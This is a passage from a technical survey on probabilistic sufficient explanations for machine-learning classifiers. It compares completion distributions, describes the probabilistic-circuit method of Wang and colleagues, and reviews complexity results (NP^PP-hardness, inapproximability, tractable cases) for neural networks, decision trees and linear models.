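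*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for breaking correlations. It distinguishes a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. Typing a different income into a loan application does not change the applicant's postcode, so to find out what the income field does, one should set it and leave the other fields at their usual distribution. The only causal assumption is that the program's inputs cause its output, which is true of any program.

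Their main objection to conditioning uses the function f(x1, x2) = x1 on data where feature 2 always equals feature 1. The function does not use feature 2, but under conditioning the Shapley values at the input (1,1) give each feature a credit of 1/4.

The choice of distribution also affects which sets count as sufficient reasons. Under conditioning, {2} has a precision of 1, so it is a minimum set for every δ above 1/2, as is {1}. Under independent draws, its precision is only 1/2. If feature 1 is a protected characteristic such as ethnicity and feature 2 is a harmless-looking proxy for it, a tool that conditions may return the proxy and omit the only feature the model uses.

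The usual objection to breaking correlations is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), a paper on tailoring Shapley values to the user, gives the example of "teenage grandmothers". A model's accuracy on test data provides no evidence about how it treats such cases, and a precision that depends on them may be of little interest to someone who will only encounter real cases. But *Rational Shapley Values* also says that impossible inputs may not matter when the aim is to recreate the model's decision boundary. Regulators might also want to know how a deployed model handles a wide range of hypothetical cases.

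*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such scores, describes a compromise that sets features as Janzing and colleagues propose but uses only realistic completions. This doesn't help when one feature exactly copies another. In their example, the only realistic completion of {2} has x1 = 1, so {2} again has a precision of 1.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they give an example for each side. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings that broke correlations. However, the test nearly guarantees this result, because it changes one input and leaves correlated inputs alone, which is the kind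 of change those rankings measure. It shows which method suits an applicant who can change one entry at a time, but not which is better in general.

The second example comes from biology, where researchers care more about the world than about any particular model. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But a less sparse linear model also spread the credit without any conditioning, so changing the model is another way to get this benefit.

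Conditioning can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a feature it doesn't take as input. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received weight in the conditional scores because it correlates with the features the model does use. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute it lacks. If the model does have the sensitive attribute as an input, however, conditioning can hide its use.

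*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the answer depend on why features correlate. In the running example, if feature 1 causes feature 2 in the world, then setting feature 1 to 1 also sets feature 2 to 1, and {1} has a precision of 1. Setting feature 2 does not affect feature 1, so {2} has a precision of 3/4. If a common cause drives both features, setting either one does not change the other, and both sets have a precision of 3/4. This approach requires knowledge of causes in the world, which a dataset alone rarely provides. The usual word for this approach, "interventional", is confusing because Janzing and colleagues also use it for setting a program's inputs, which requires no causal knowledge.

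When a sufficient reason has high conditional precision, someone who knows the fixed features can usually predict the decision on real cases, whereas high precision under independent draws means that the fixed features usually keep the decision the same even when the others vary freely. People often read a sufficient reason as a rule about similar cases, so the case for conditioning is stronger than it is for Shapley values. But an applicant who wants to know which features the model relied on needs independent draws, because they break the correlations between features.

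It is probably best to report both precisions when they differ. In the running example, {1} has a precision of 1 under conditioning and 3/4 under independent draws. The gap shows that the decision also depends on feature 2, which occurs together with feature 1 in real inputs.

### Probabilistic sufficient explanations

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) bases its method on conditioning. The method learns the data distribution as a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can compute the exact probability of any partial input in time proportional to the circuit's size. The circuit can also quickly generate random completions that follow the correlations it has learned.

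Computing p(S) exactly is still hard, even for some very simple classifiers and distributions. Wang and colleagues therefore optimise the expected prediction instead. Many classifiers produce a score and return 1 if the score reaches a threshold T. The expected prediction EP(S) is the average score over the completions of S, while p(S) depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. EP(S) can be computed efficiently for some combinations of classifier and circuit, including decision trees.

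A high expected prediction also guarantees a certain precision. Suppose the decision is 1 and no completion of S scores above U. Completions that change the decision score below T, and the rest score at most U, so

EP(S) < T·(1 − p(S)) + U·p(S), which gives p(S) > (EP(S) − T) / (U − T).

With T = 0.5 and U = 1, an expected prediction of 0.9 guarantees a precision above 0.8. A guarantee of 0.95 requires an expected prediction of at least 0.975.

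Wang and colleagues see an advantage in using scores, because a score of 0.99 and a score just above the threshold count the same towards p(S). A doctor, for example, cares about the odds that a patient has cancer as well as the yes-or-no answer. But expected prediction and precision can rank explanations differently. If every completion of one set scores 0.6, its expected prediction is 0.6 and its precision is 1. If 90% of the completions of another set score 1 and the rest score 0, both its expected prediction and its precision are 0.9. The method ranks the second set higher despite its lower precision.

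The user sets a maximum size k, and the method finds the set within that limit that has the highest expected prediction. The usual problem instead fixes δ and looks for the smallest set. If several sets tie, the method picks the one whose fixed values occur together most often in the data. This favours smaller sets, because fixing another value can never make a combination more common.

The search starts from the empty set and works as follows.

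1. Add each unused feature, one at a time, to every set on the current shortlist.
2. Rank the enlarged sets by expected prediction and keep the best b of them as the new shortlist.
3. Repeat until the sets have k features, and return the best set found along the way.

With n features, this evaluates at most n·k·b sets, or 117,600 for a 784-pixel image with k = 30 and b = 5. The search is greedy, so it can miss the best set. But it considers small sets first, whereas deletion can get stuck at a large one.

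Wang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, reduced to telling 3s from 5s in black-and-white images, and on Adult, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each classifier was a forest of six decision trees. Wang and colleagues compared the results with those of Anchors, a widely used tool that searches for short, high-precision rules by sampling its own variations of the input. On MNIST, they gave Anchors a target precision of 0.95. The table shows averages, with every precision measured under the learned circuit.

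| Dataset | Explanation | Features | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anchors | varies | 0.66 |
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues, same size as Anchors | varies | 0.86 |
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues, k = 10 | up to 10 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues, k = 20 | up to 20 | 1.00 |
| Adult | Strict reason | 4.3 | 1 |
| Adult | Anchors | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| Adult | Wang and colleagues, k = 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
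| Adult | Wang and colleagues, k = 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Adult | Wang and colleagues, k = 3 | 3 | 0.98 |

Wang and colleagues used 50 MNIST test images and estimated each precision from 10,000 random completions. They conclude that Anchors is overconfident, since its rules reach 0.66 instead of 0.95. But Anchors aimed for 0.95 under its own sampling distribution, not the circuit's, so the shortfall reflects both errors in its estimates and the change of distribution. Wang and colleagues' method also had an advantage, because it used the same circuit to choose its explanations. Still, the result shows that a precision from one distribution may not carry over to another. On Adult, where Anchors did not have this problem, its two-feature rules did slightly better than those from Wang and colleagues' method.

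The explanations look reasonable. Most of the chosen pixels lie in the upper half of the image, where 3s and 5s differ, and some are black pixels where the other digit would have a stroke. For some misclassified images, a viewer can guess the classifier's wrong answer from the 30 chosen pixels alone. Finding 30 pixels took 347 seconds on 16 processor threads, compared with 454 seconds for Anchors. Finding an explanation the same size as the one from Anchors took 45 seconds.

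On Adult, the probabilistic explanations used two features, while strict reasons needed 4.3 on average. This comparison used only 11 features, because Wang and colleagues removed three to make a brute-force search for the strict reasons feasible. The probability of 0.95 is an average over inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so many explanations must fall below it. A user who needs δ = 0.95 for every decision would have to check each feature set separately.

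### When the empty set is enough

As the previous section showed, the empty set's precision is the base rate of the decision, so the empty set passes whenever that rate is at least δ. The same δ can therefore be much harder to reach for one of a classifier's decisions than for another. With the classifier that approves 97% of applications and δ = 0.95, explaining an approval takes no features, but the features that explain a rejection must raise the precision from 3% to at least 95%.

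The base rate, like any other precision, depends on the distribution. Under the distance-weighted distribution, it measures how stable the decision is near the explained input, and it rises towards 1 as σ grows. The table shows this for the running example.

| σ | Chance that a free feature changes | p(∅) | p({3}) | p({1}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
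| 2 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.895 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.955 |

At σ = 2, the empty set passes at δ = 0.8. At σ = 3, both the empty set and {3} pass at δ = 0.9, even though feature 3 counts against the decision. Above a σ of about 3.6, the empty set passes even at δ = 0.95. A short explanation under a large σ may therefore show only that few inputs near x get a different decision. The lengths of explanations can be meaningfully compared only if they use the same σ.

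Koriche and colleagues call an explanation with no conditions degenerate and set that case aside. Wang and colleagues fix the explanation's size instead of δ, which also makes empty explanations less likely, because the search adds a feature whenever doing so raises the expected prediction.

Reporting the base rate alongside the precision shows how much the chosen features contribute. In the running example, fixing feature 1 lowers the failure rate from 0.375 to 0.25 under the uniform distribution, removing a third of the failures. It removes nearly half of them at σ = 2 and all of them under conditioning.

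## How hard the smallest δ-relevant set is to find for a neural network

Once a user has chosen δ and a completion distribution, they need a small feature set that passes the test. For neural networks, finding the smallest such set is harder in the worst case than finding the smallest strict reason, even though the test is more lenient. The extra difficulty comes from computing precision exactly, and it disappears if the test may be slightly inexact. Choosing which features to fix remains hard even then. Unless stated otherwise, all features below are binary and all completions are equally likely.

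### Classes for counting and sampling

One counterexample shows that a set is not a strict reason, but a set's precision depends on how many completions keep the decision. Four more complexity classes describe such counting problems.

- #P contains the problems of counting how many valid certificates there are, for example how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. This example is known as model counting.
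- PP contains the yes-or-no problems that ask whether more than half of all possible certificates are valid. The majority can be as slim as a single certificate.
- BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm using random numbers answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as the user likes.
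- NP^PP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, provided it has a solver that answers any PP question in one step.

Computing p(S) exactly for a set with m free features means counting how many of its 2^m completions keep the decision. Checking only whether this count exceeds a threshold is hardly easier, because repeated checks with different thresholds can determine the exact count. With 20 free features, this takes about 20 checks, each halving the remaining range.

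### The completeness theorem

Wäldchen and colleagues studied Boolean circuits, which compute a function with AND, OR and NOT gates. They proved that deciding whether a circuit has a δ-relevant set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete. Their 2019 preprint proves this for 1/2 ≤ δ < 1, and the 2021 journal version extends it to 0 < δ < 1. The result holds for each fixed δ in that range, so no choice of δ within it makes the problem easy.

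The hardness carries over to ReLU networks because they can imitate circuits gate by gate. For inputs a and b that are 0 or 1:

- NOT a is 1 − a;
- a AND b is max(0, a + b − 1);
- a OR b is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b).

The running example, (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) − max(0, 1 − x3)). All weights and biases in this network are −1, 0 or 1.

The NP in NP^PP comes from choosing the set, and the PP comes from testing it. In the majority vote with 101 inputs, there are about 1.6 × 10^18 sets of 16 features, each with 2^85 (about 4 × 10^25) completions. Because the majority vote is symmetric, there is no need to go through all these sets and completions, but a general algorithm can't rely on symmetry.

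The problem belongs to NP^PP if testing one set is a PP problem, since the set can serve as the certificate. PP questions have a threshold of 1/2, so the test has to convert the threshold δ to 1/2. For δ = 3/4, an algorithm can draw a random completion and toss a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. It answers yes if the completion keeps the decision and the coin lands heads. The probability of a yes is 2/3 · p(S), which reaches 1/2 exactly when p(S) reaches 3/4. PP requires strictly more than half, so the coin needs a slightly higher chance of heads. A small enough increase won't make the test accept a set with p(S) below 3/4, because p(S) can only change in steps of 1/2^m.

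### The reduction from E-MAJ-SAT

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard by reducing E-MAJ-SAT, an NP^PP-complete problem, to it. An instance of E-MAJ-SAT consists of a formula and a number k. The question is whether some assignment to the first k variables makes the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the others.

An example is the formula Φ(u, r1, r2) = (u OR r1) AND (r1 OR r2) with k = 1. Three of the four assignments to r1 and r2 satisfy it when u = 1, but only two do when u = 0. The answer is yes because of u = 1.

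Three differences between the problems complicate the translation. E-MAJ-SAT lets the solver choose the value of a variable, whereas an explanation can only fix a feature at the value it already has or leave it free. An explanation can also fix any feature, not just the first k. Finally, the explanation problem uses a threshold of δ instead of 1/2.

To represent the choice of a value for u, the construction adds a duplicate feature v and sets u = 0 and v = 1 in the explained input. Fixing u represents choosing 0, and fixing v represents choosing 1. The new classifier returns Φ(u, r1, r2) when u and v agree. When they disagree, another free feature t flips that result with probability 1/2, so the output is 1 exactly half the time. Therefore, only completions with u = v can move the overall probability of a 1 above or below 1/2.

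| Fixed features | Meaning | Completions that get a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u | u = 0 | 1/2 |
| v | u = 1 | 5/8 |
| u and v | contradictory | 1/2 |
| neither | no choice made | 9/16 |

Fixing v gives more than 1/2, as it should, and fixing u does not. Fixing both always makes them disagree, which gives exactly 1/2. Fixing neither also gives more than 1/2 here, but this is not a problem because its value is the average of the values for fixing u and fixing v. Whenever that average exceeds 1/2, at least one of the two values does as well.

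This step shrinks the margins considerably. Suppose that, with k variables fixed to their chosen values, a share q of the remaining assignments satisfies the formula. After duplication, the share becomes 1/2 + (q − 1/2)/2^k, because the other member of each pair matches only half the time. With k = 50, a share of 3/4 falls to about 2 × 10^−16 above 1/2. The proof therefore relies on a test that can detect such small differences.

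The construction must next force the explanation to fix the intended features, which are the originals and their duplicates. It pairs each intended feature a with a feature b that is 1 in the explained input. The classifier returns 0 unless, in every pair, a has its original value or b is 1. The permitted size of the explanation equals the number of intended features.

Fixing a or b guarantees that pair's condition, while leaving both free satisfies it with probability 3/4. If three pairs have neither feature fixed, the precision is at most (3/4)^3, or about 0.42, which is below 1/2. The solver can therefore use at most two fixed features outside the pairs. Fixing those two doesn't help, because the construction replaces each feature outside the pairs with three copies and uses only whether the number of ones among them is odd. Even with two copies fixed, the free third copy makes that number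 odd with probability 1/2. The solver can also leave any number of the intended features free, since fixing b satisfies the pair's condition while a remains random.

To move the threshold from 1/2 to δ = 0.95, the construction combines the classifier, by OR, with an independent function that is 1 with probability close to 0.9. A precision of 1/2 then becomes 1/2 + 1/2 · 0.9 = 0.95. For δ = 0.3, it uses AND with a function that is 1 with probability close to 0.6. These functions depend on new features that are all 0 in the explained input. Fixing any of them at 0 can only make an output of 1 less likely, so fixing them never helps. To ensure that the explained input itself gets a 1 whatever the original formula returns, the construction also adds an AND of many features that are all 1 in that input but almost never all 1 at random.

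The two versions of the theorem differ because their proofs take these steps in a different order. Wäldchen and colleagues' preprint shifts the threshold before forcing the choice, so its argument about uncovered pairs needs δ to be at least 1/2. The journal version forces the choice while the threshold is still 1/2, and can then move the threshold in either direction.

### Why tolerance raises the worst-case cost

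Checking whether a set is δ-relevant is harder than checking whether it is a strict reason, even though the test for δ-relevance is more lenient and every strict reason passes it.

A single counterexample rules out a strict reason but not a δ-relevant set. With 20 free features and δ = 0.95, a set may have up to 52,428 failing completions out of 1,048,576 and still pass, so refuting it by listing failures takes 52,429 of them. With 100 free features, the list would have more than 10^28 entries, and no short certificate is known to replace it in general. Testing whether a set is δ-relevant is PP-hard, and PP contains coNP, the class that the strict test belongs to.

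The same holds for finding a minimum set. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) shows that the version with strict reasons is Σ2p-complete for neural networks. Seinosuke Toda's 1991 theorem implies that NP^PP contains every problem in Σ2p, so the relaxed problem is at least as hard as the strict one in the worst case, and most researchers believe that it is harder.

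### What a probability gap changes

The PP-hardness depends on borderline cases. If p(S) is either exactly 0.95 or one completion short of it, a test at δ = 0.95 has to tell the two apart. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that users rarely care about such cases, since the choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary anyway. They therefore introduce a probability gap γ and ask for less:

- The answer must be yes if some set of at most k features has a precision of at least δ.
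- It must be no if every set of at most k features has a precision below δ − γ.
- In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

In the majority vote with 101 inputs, the minimum set has 16 features at δ = 0.95 and 13 at δ = 0.90. With a gap of 0.05, an algorithm looking for the minimum size may return any number from 13 to 16.

Sampling is now enough to test a set. The algorithm draws 2 ln 3 / γ² random completions, rounded up, and accepts the set if the share that keeps the decision is at least δ − γ/2, halfway between the two limits. The answer can be wrong only if the sampled share differs from the true precision by at least γ/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean, the probability of this is at most e^(−Nγ²/2) for N samples, which is at most 1/3 for the sample size used here.

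For γ = 0.05 this takes 879 completions, and at δ = 0.95 the set passes if at least 814 of them leave the decision unchanged. For γ = 0.01 it takes 21,973. Lowering the chance of error from a third to one in a thousand at γ = 0.05 would take about 5,500 completions. Neither the number of features nor the size of the network appears in the formula, although each completion requires running the network once.

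Without a gap, sampling does not help. Detecting a difference of one completion among 2^20 would require a γ of about one in a million. By the formula, that would take about 2.4 trillion samples, far more than the million or so completions that an algorithm could check one by one.

Once small errors are acceptable, testing a probabilistic reason becomes easier than testing a strict one. The relaxed test takes a few hundred or a few thousand runs of the network. The strict test stays coNP-complete, because a single failing completion among 2^100 matters and sampling will almost certainly miss it. The relaxed test is fast because the gap allows the algorithm to be wrong about sets near the threshold; including a failure rate in the definition isn't enough by itself.

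With the gap, the whole problem falls from NP^PP to NP^BPP. An algorithm that has guessed a set can check it by sampling, so the remaining difficulty is choosing the set. Most researchers expect that BPP equals P, in which case NP^BPP equals NP.

### Why choosing the set stays hard

Wäldchen and colleagues show that even finding a set close to the smallest size is hard in general. Let n be the number of features. For any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of n^(1−α) of the minimum unless P = NP. This holds for every δ strictly between 0 and 1 and for every gap smaller than δ.

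Returning all n features gives a set at most n times the minimum size, and the theorem rules out nearly any improvement on this trivial guarantee. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the factor n^(1−α) is about 3,981. If the minimum set had two features, an algorithm with this guarantee could return nearly 8,000.

The proof starts from SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a given formula. It turns the formula into a classifier whose smallest δ-relevant set is small if the formula is satisfiable and much larger if it is not. The example below uses a formula with ten variables, δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.05.

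1. Replace each variable by an AND of eight new features, all equal to 1 in the explained input. Fixing all eight sets the variable to 1. Leaving them free sets it to 0 with probability 255/256, so the choice of features to fix amounts to a choice of assignment.
2. Add 10,001 padding features, also equal to 1 in the explained input. The classifier returns 1 if the formula is true or if all the padding features are 1. The explained input therefore always gets a 1.
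3. If some assignment satisfies the formula, fix the features for the variables that it sets to 1. This takes at most 80 features, and the other variables all come out as 0 with probability at least 1 − 10/256, or about 0.96, so the set passes.
4. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the decision stays at 1 only when all the padding features are 1. Any set of 10,000 or fewer features leaves at least one of them free, so its precision is at most 1/2.

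The minimum is therefore either at most 80 or at least 10,001. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 125 of the minimum would return at most 10,000 features in the first case and more in the second, so we could tell from the size of its answer whether the formula is satisfiable. Adding more padding rules out larger factors in the same way.

The gap does not make the problem easier, because the construction does not rely on borderline cases. For an unsatisfiable formula, every set of up to 10,000 features has a precision of at most 1/2, far below δ − γ = 0.90, and a modest sample is enough to show this for any given set. The problem is hard because the one good set has to be found among a vast number of bad ones.

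It also depends on precision not being monotone, meaning that fixing more features can lower it. A satisfying assignment may need some variables to be 0, and fixing the features of those variables can make an otherwise passing set fail. If adding features never lowered precision, fixing all 80 would pass whenever any selection of them did, so a single test would show whether such a selection exists.

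The exponent 1 − α describes growth as n increases and is not a prediction for any particular image. To reach α = 0.5, the construction would turn the ten-variable formula into a classifier with about 26,000 features. For α = 0.1, the classifier would need about 10^22 features. A ten-variable formula is also easy to solve by trying all 1,024 assignments, so the theorem matters only for much larger formulas.

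*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) reaches similar conclusions for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs. It proves that approximating the minimum probabilistic reason within a factor of n^(1/2−α) is NP-hard for any positive α. For strict reasons that have to hold only near the explained input, the same approximation is Σ2p-hard. This fits the pattern that probabilistic reasons are easier to find than strict ones when an approximate answer is enough, although both results are only lower bounds on the difficulty.

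Bassan and colleagues draw the free features from a fixed dataset, so an algorithm can test a set by going through the rows to compute its precision. Finding a subset-minimal δ-relevant set is still hard, since no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every neural network unless P = NP. For minimum sets, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed approximation factor unless P = NP, even when the dataset has just one row.

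With only one row, each feature set has a single completion, so one run of the network tests it. Suppose the explained input is all ones and the row is all zeros. Fixing the features in S then produces the input that has ones exactly on S, so finding the smallest passing set means finding the input with the fewest ones that the network classifies as 1. This is hard even without any counting or sampling, because a network can encode any Boolean formula.

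### When the explanation is known to be short

Users mostly want explanations with only a few features, so the hardness might not matter if it arose only for large k. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) argues for studying such restrictions because a problem that is intractable in general can become efficiently solvable when the explanations are small or the models are simple in some respect.

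Parameterized complexity studies how the time needed to solve a problem depends on a parameter, here the size k of the set. Trying every set of k out of n features takes about n^k steps, which is polynomial for each fixed k but grows quickly as k increases. A 784-pixel image has about 35 quadrillion sets of seven pixels. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in a running time where the exponent of n does not depend on k, such as 2^k · n². For the same image and k = 7, that algorithm would take only about 79 million steps.

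Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider (2023), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, show that small k alone probably does not bring this improvement. They prove that finding a strict explanation of at most k features is W[2]-hard, which is strong evidence that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. Their explanations must rule out every differently classified example in a finite list, rather than every possible completion. Koriche and colleagues cite the result as holding even for monotone neural networks at δ = 1.

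The link between the two settings is short. The proof by Ordyniak and colleagues starts from the hitting set problem, which asks for at most k elements that include at least one member of every set in a given collection. For the collection {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, the elements 2 and 3 are enough and no single element is. Now take the classifier

(x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x3 OR x4)

at the input (1,1,1,1). It is monotone, and a small network can compute it. The worst completion sets every free feature to 0, so a feature set is a strict reason exactly when it contains a feature from each bracket. The smallest strict reason is therefore the smallest hitting set, here {2,3}. Testing a set takes one run of the network, so the hardness again comes entirely from the choice.

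Ordyniak and colleagues show that the problem becomes tractable if k is small and, in addition, every differently classified example differs from the explained input in only a few features. An algorithm can repeatedly pick such an example that the current set does not rule out, and try adding each feature on which it differs from the input. If there are never more than five such features, the algorithm explores at most 5^k branches, or 3,125 for k = 5. This works for a finite list of examples, but many of an image's possible completions that receive a different decision will differ from the image in hundreds of pixels.

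### What the results mean for trained networks

Unless P = NP, no tool can run in polynomial time on every network and also guarantee a δ-relevant set close to the minimum size, because such a tool could be used to solve SAT in polynomial time. This applies to any method, including the many that score an image's pixels and keep the highest-scoring ones. Other forms of explanation are not necessarily easier to find. Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the best short linear explanation for a neural network, judged by how often the decision changes among inputs that match it, is also NP^PP-hard.

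The theorems concern only the worst case over all networks, and the hard networks in the proofs encode logical formulas, so they do not show that typical explanations of trained networks are hard to find. A network trained to recognise digits may behave far more regularly. Worst-case hardness has often been a poor guide to practice. SAT is NP-complete, yet modern solvers handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables. In the experiments on decision trees described earlier, deletion came within 0.2 features of the minimum on average, although the problem is NP-hard for trees too.

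Whether trained networks are similarly benign is an open question. Wäldchen and colleagues note that limiting depth or weights is not enough to prove that they are, because networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can already represent the hard cases. Any helpful restriction would have to come from the structure of the training data, which they consider too poorly understood for such a proof. They conclude that users have to rely on heuristics and evaluate them by experiment.

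Such experiments can check an explanation's precision much more easily than its minimality. A few thousand random completions are enough to confirm that a set of 200 pixels has a precision of about 0.95, however the heuristic found it. No comparably fast check can show that 20 pixels would not have been enough, so the size of a heuristic's explanation is only an upper limit on the minimum size.

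## Models and questions for which the problem gets easier

For a neural network, computing a set's exact precision is hard, and so is choosing which set to test. Simpler models remove one of these difficulties. For a decision tree, the exact precision is easy to compute but the choice is still hard, while for a linear model the reverse is true. The problem also gets easier if we ask for high precision on average over all inputs instead of for one decision. Some guarantees then become possible even for neural networks. Features are again binary and all completions equally likely, unless stated otherwise.

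### Decision trees: easy to test, hard to choose

An algorithm can compute p(S) for a decision tree by going through the leaves that give the explained decision and skipping any that require a fixed feature to take a different value. If the path to a remaining leaf tests u free features, a random completion reaches that leaf with probability 1/2^u, and p(S) is the sum of these probabilities.

A decision tree for the running example (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) can test feature 3 first and return 1 if it is 0. Otherwise it tests features 1 and 2 and returns 1 only if both are 1. With feature 1 fixed at 1, a random completion reaches the leaf for x3 = 0 with probability 1/2 and the leaf for x1 = x2 = x3 = 1 with probability 1/4, so p({1}) is 3/4, as before.

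Testing a set takes one traversal of the tree, so the problem of deciding whether some set of at most k features passes the test drops from NP^PP to NP. Finding a smallest set is still hard. Arenas and colleagues prove that, for every fixed δ above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum δ-relevant set for every tree unless P = NP.

Their result for subset-minimal sets is more surprising, because deletion finds subset-minimal strict reasons for trees in polynomial time. The proof starts from the related problem of deciding whether we can free one or more features of a given set without lowering its precision. If freeing a single feature works, deletion soon finds it. In the hard cases, only freeing a large group works, and finding such a group can be as hard as the clique problem, where the task is to decide whether a graph contains k points that are all joined to one another.

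Formulas made of short clauses connect the two problems. Suppose a formula has 64 clauses, each an OR of at most two variables or negated variables. A tree can use six free features to pick one clause at random and then check whether it holds. The precision is the expected number of clauses that hold, divided by 64, so freeing features without lowering the precision means freeing variables without lowering this expected number.

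A simple encoding connects the problem to cliques in a graph. Each vertex gets a variable, and all the variables start fixed at 1.

- Two joined points a and b get the clauses (a OR NOT b) and (b OR NOT a). Freeing either variable loses half a clause on average, and freeing the other as well loses nothing more.
- Two points that are not joined get several copies of (a OR b). Each copy loses a quarter of a clause, but only if both variables are free.
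- Each point a also gets copies of (NOT a), which gain half a clause each when a is free. There are just enough copies that freeing a alone loses half a clause overall.

Freeing three variables therefore loses half a clause for each variable but gains back half a clause for each joined pair among them. If all three points are joined to each other, the gains cancel the losses. Freeing one variable or one joined pair loses half a clause, and the penalty for unjoined pairs rules out the other groups, so the expected number can be kept from falling only if the graph contains a triangle. With fewer copies of (NOT a), the clique has to be larger.

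Arenas and colleagues use a complicated construction to prove that a solver for subset-minimal sets could answer such questions. Their proof treats δ as part of the input, so it does not establish whether the problem is hard at a particular value such as 0.95.

### Approximate and exact answers for trees

Accepting a set close to the minimum size does not make the problem easier in the worst case. Kozachinskiy (2023) shows in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* that, for any small ε above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two kinds of tree with n features, unless SAT can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. In the first kind, some set of at most n^ε features has a precision of at least 1 − ε. In the second, even a precision of ε takes at least n − n^ε features. For example, at n = 10,000 and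 ε = 0.1, two features are enough for a precision of 0.9 in the first kind, while the second needs at least 9,998 features for a precision of 0.1.

The corresponding proof for networks encodes a SAT formula in the classifier. This fails for trees, because a satisfying assignment can be read off any leaf labelled 1. Kozachinskiy instead starts from a problem where each clause lists variables, exactly one of which must be 1. For a suitable clause length, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some assignment satisfies every clause from instances where no assignment satisfies more than half of them.

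The tree picks a clause at random and reads its variables and one extra feature z. It returns 1 if exactly one of the variables is 0, or if all of them are 1 and z is 0. The explained input has only ones, so an explanation can fix features only at 1. If it leaves z and exactly one variable of the clause free, the tree returns 1 with probability 3/4. For every other choice, the probability is at most 5/8. The best explanation therefore leaves free exactly the variables that a satisfying assignment would set to 1.

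The difference in precision is small at first, so Kozachinskiy widens it by chaining many independent copies of the tree into one tree that returns 1 if enough of the copies do. This combined tree has quasi-polynomial size, which is why the theorem needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Added padding features then turn low precision into large size, as in the proof for networks.

Exact answers are still possible for many trees, because SAT solvers often handle NP-complete problems well. Arenas and colleagues encode the search for a minimum set as a formula. For strict reasons, the formula only has to ensure that no completion reaches a leaf with a different decision. For δ below 1, it also has to add up the completions at each leaf in binary and compare the total with δ. With 50 features, 1,000 nodes and k = 10, the formula's size is about 1,500 for strict reasons and about 2.5 million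 for δ below 1, ignoring constant factors.

### Trees and monotone models that allow efficient algorithms

Much of the difficulty with trees comes from features that appear in several branches, because fixing such a feature can help in one branch and hurt in another. If every feature appears only once, an algorithm can work from the leaves up. For each node and each number s, it computes B(s), the highest precision achievable by fixing at most s features at or below that node. Suppose the node tests feature i, the input being explained goes to child a, and the other child is b.

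- If i is fixed, all completions go to a, so the best precision is B(s − 1) for child a.
- If i is free, half the completions go each way. The best precision is the average of B(r) for a and B(s − r) for b, with r chosen to make this average as large as possible.

B(s) is the larger of the two results. The smallest s for which B(s) reaches δ at the root is the minimum size.

Arenas and colleagues extend this method to trees with a bounded split number. For each node, some features may appear both at or below it and elsewhere in the tree, and the split number is the largest number of these shared features at any node. If it is at most c, the algorithm stores a separate result for each choice of which shared features to fix, so there are up to 2^c results per node and size. With 1,000 nodes and sizes from 0 to 10, that is at most 352,000 results for c = 5 and about 12 trillion for c = 30. Trees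 trained on data often test the same feature in many branches, so large trees probably have split numbers too high for the method to be practical.

Monotone classifiers also allow an efficient search, because repeated deletion is guaranteed to reach a subset-minimal set. With n features, the search takes at most n(n + 1)/2 precision tests, or 1,275 for 50 features. It runs in polynomial time if each test does, which is the case for monotone trees and for monotone decision diagrams in which no path checks a feature twice. Minimum sets are still hard to find for monotone trees at δ = 1. Arenas and colleagues left open whether the same is true at every other fixed δ.

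### Linear models: easy to choose, hard to test

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold t. The majority vote is a linear model whose weights are all 1. Every linear model becomes monotone if we swap 0 and 1 in each feature that has a negative weight. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* proves that every locally minimal set for a linear model is subset-minimal if the features are independent, even if they have different probabilities of being 1.

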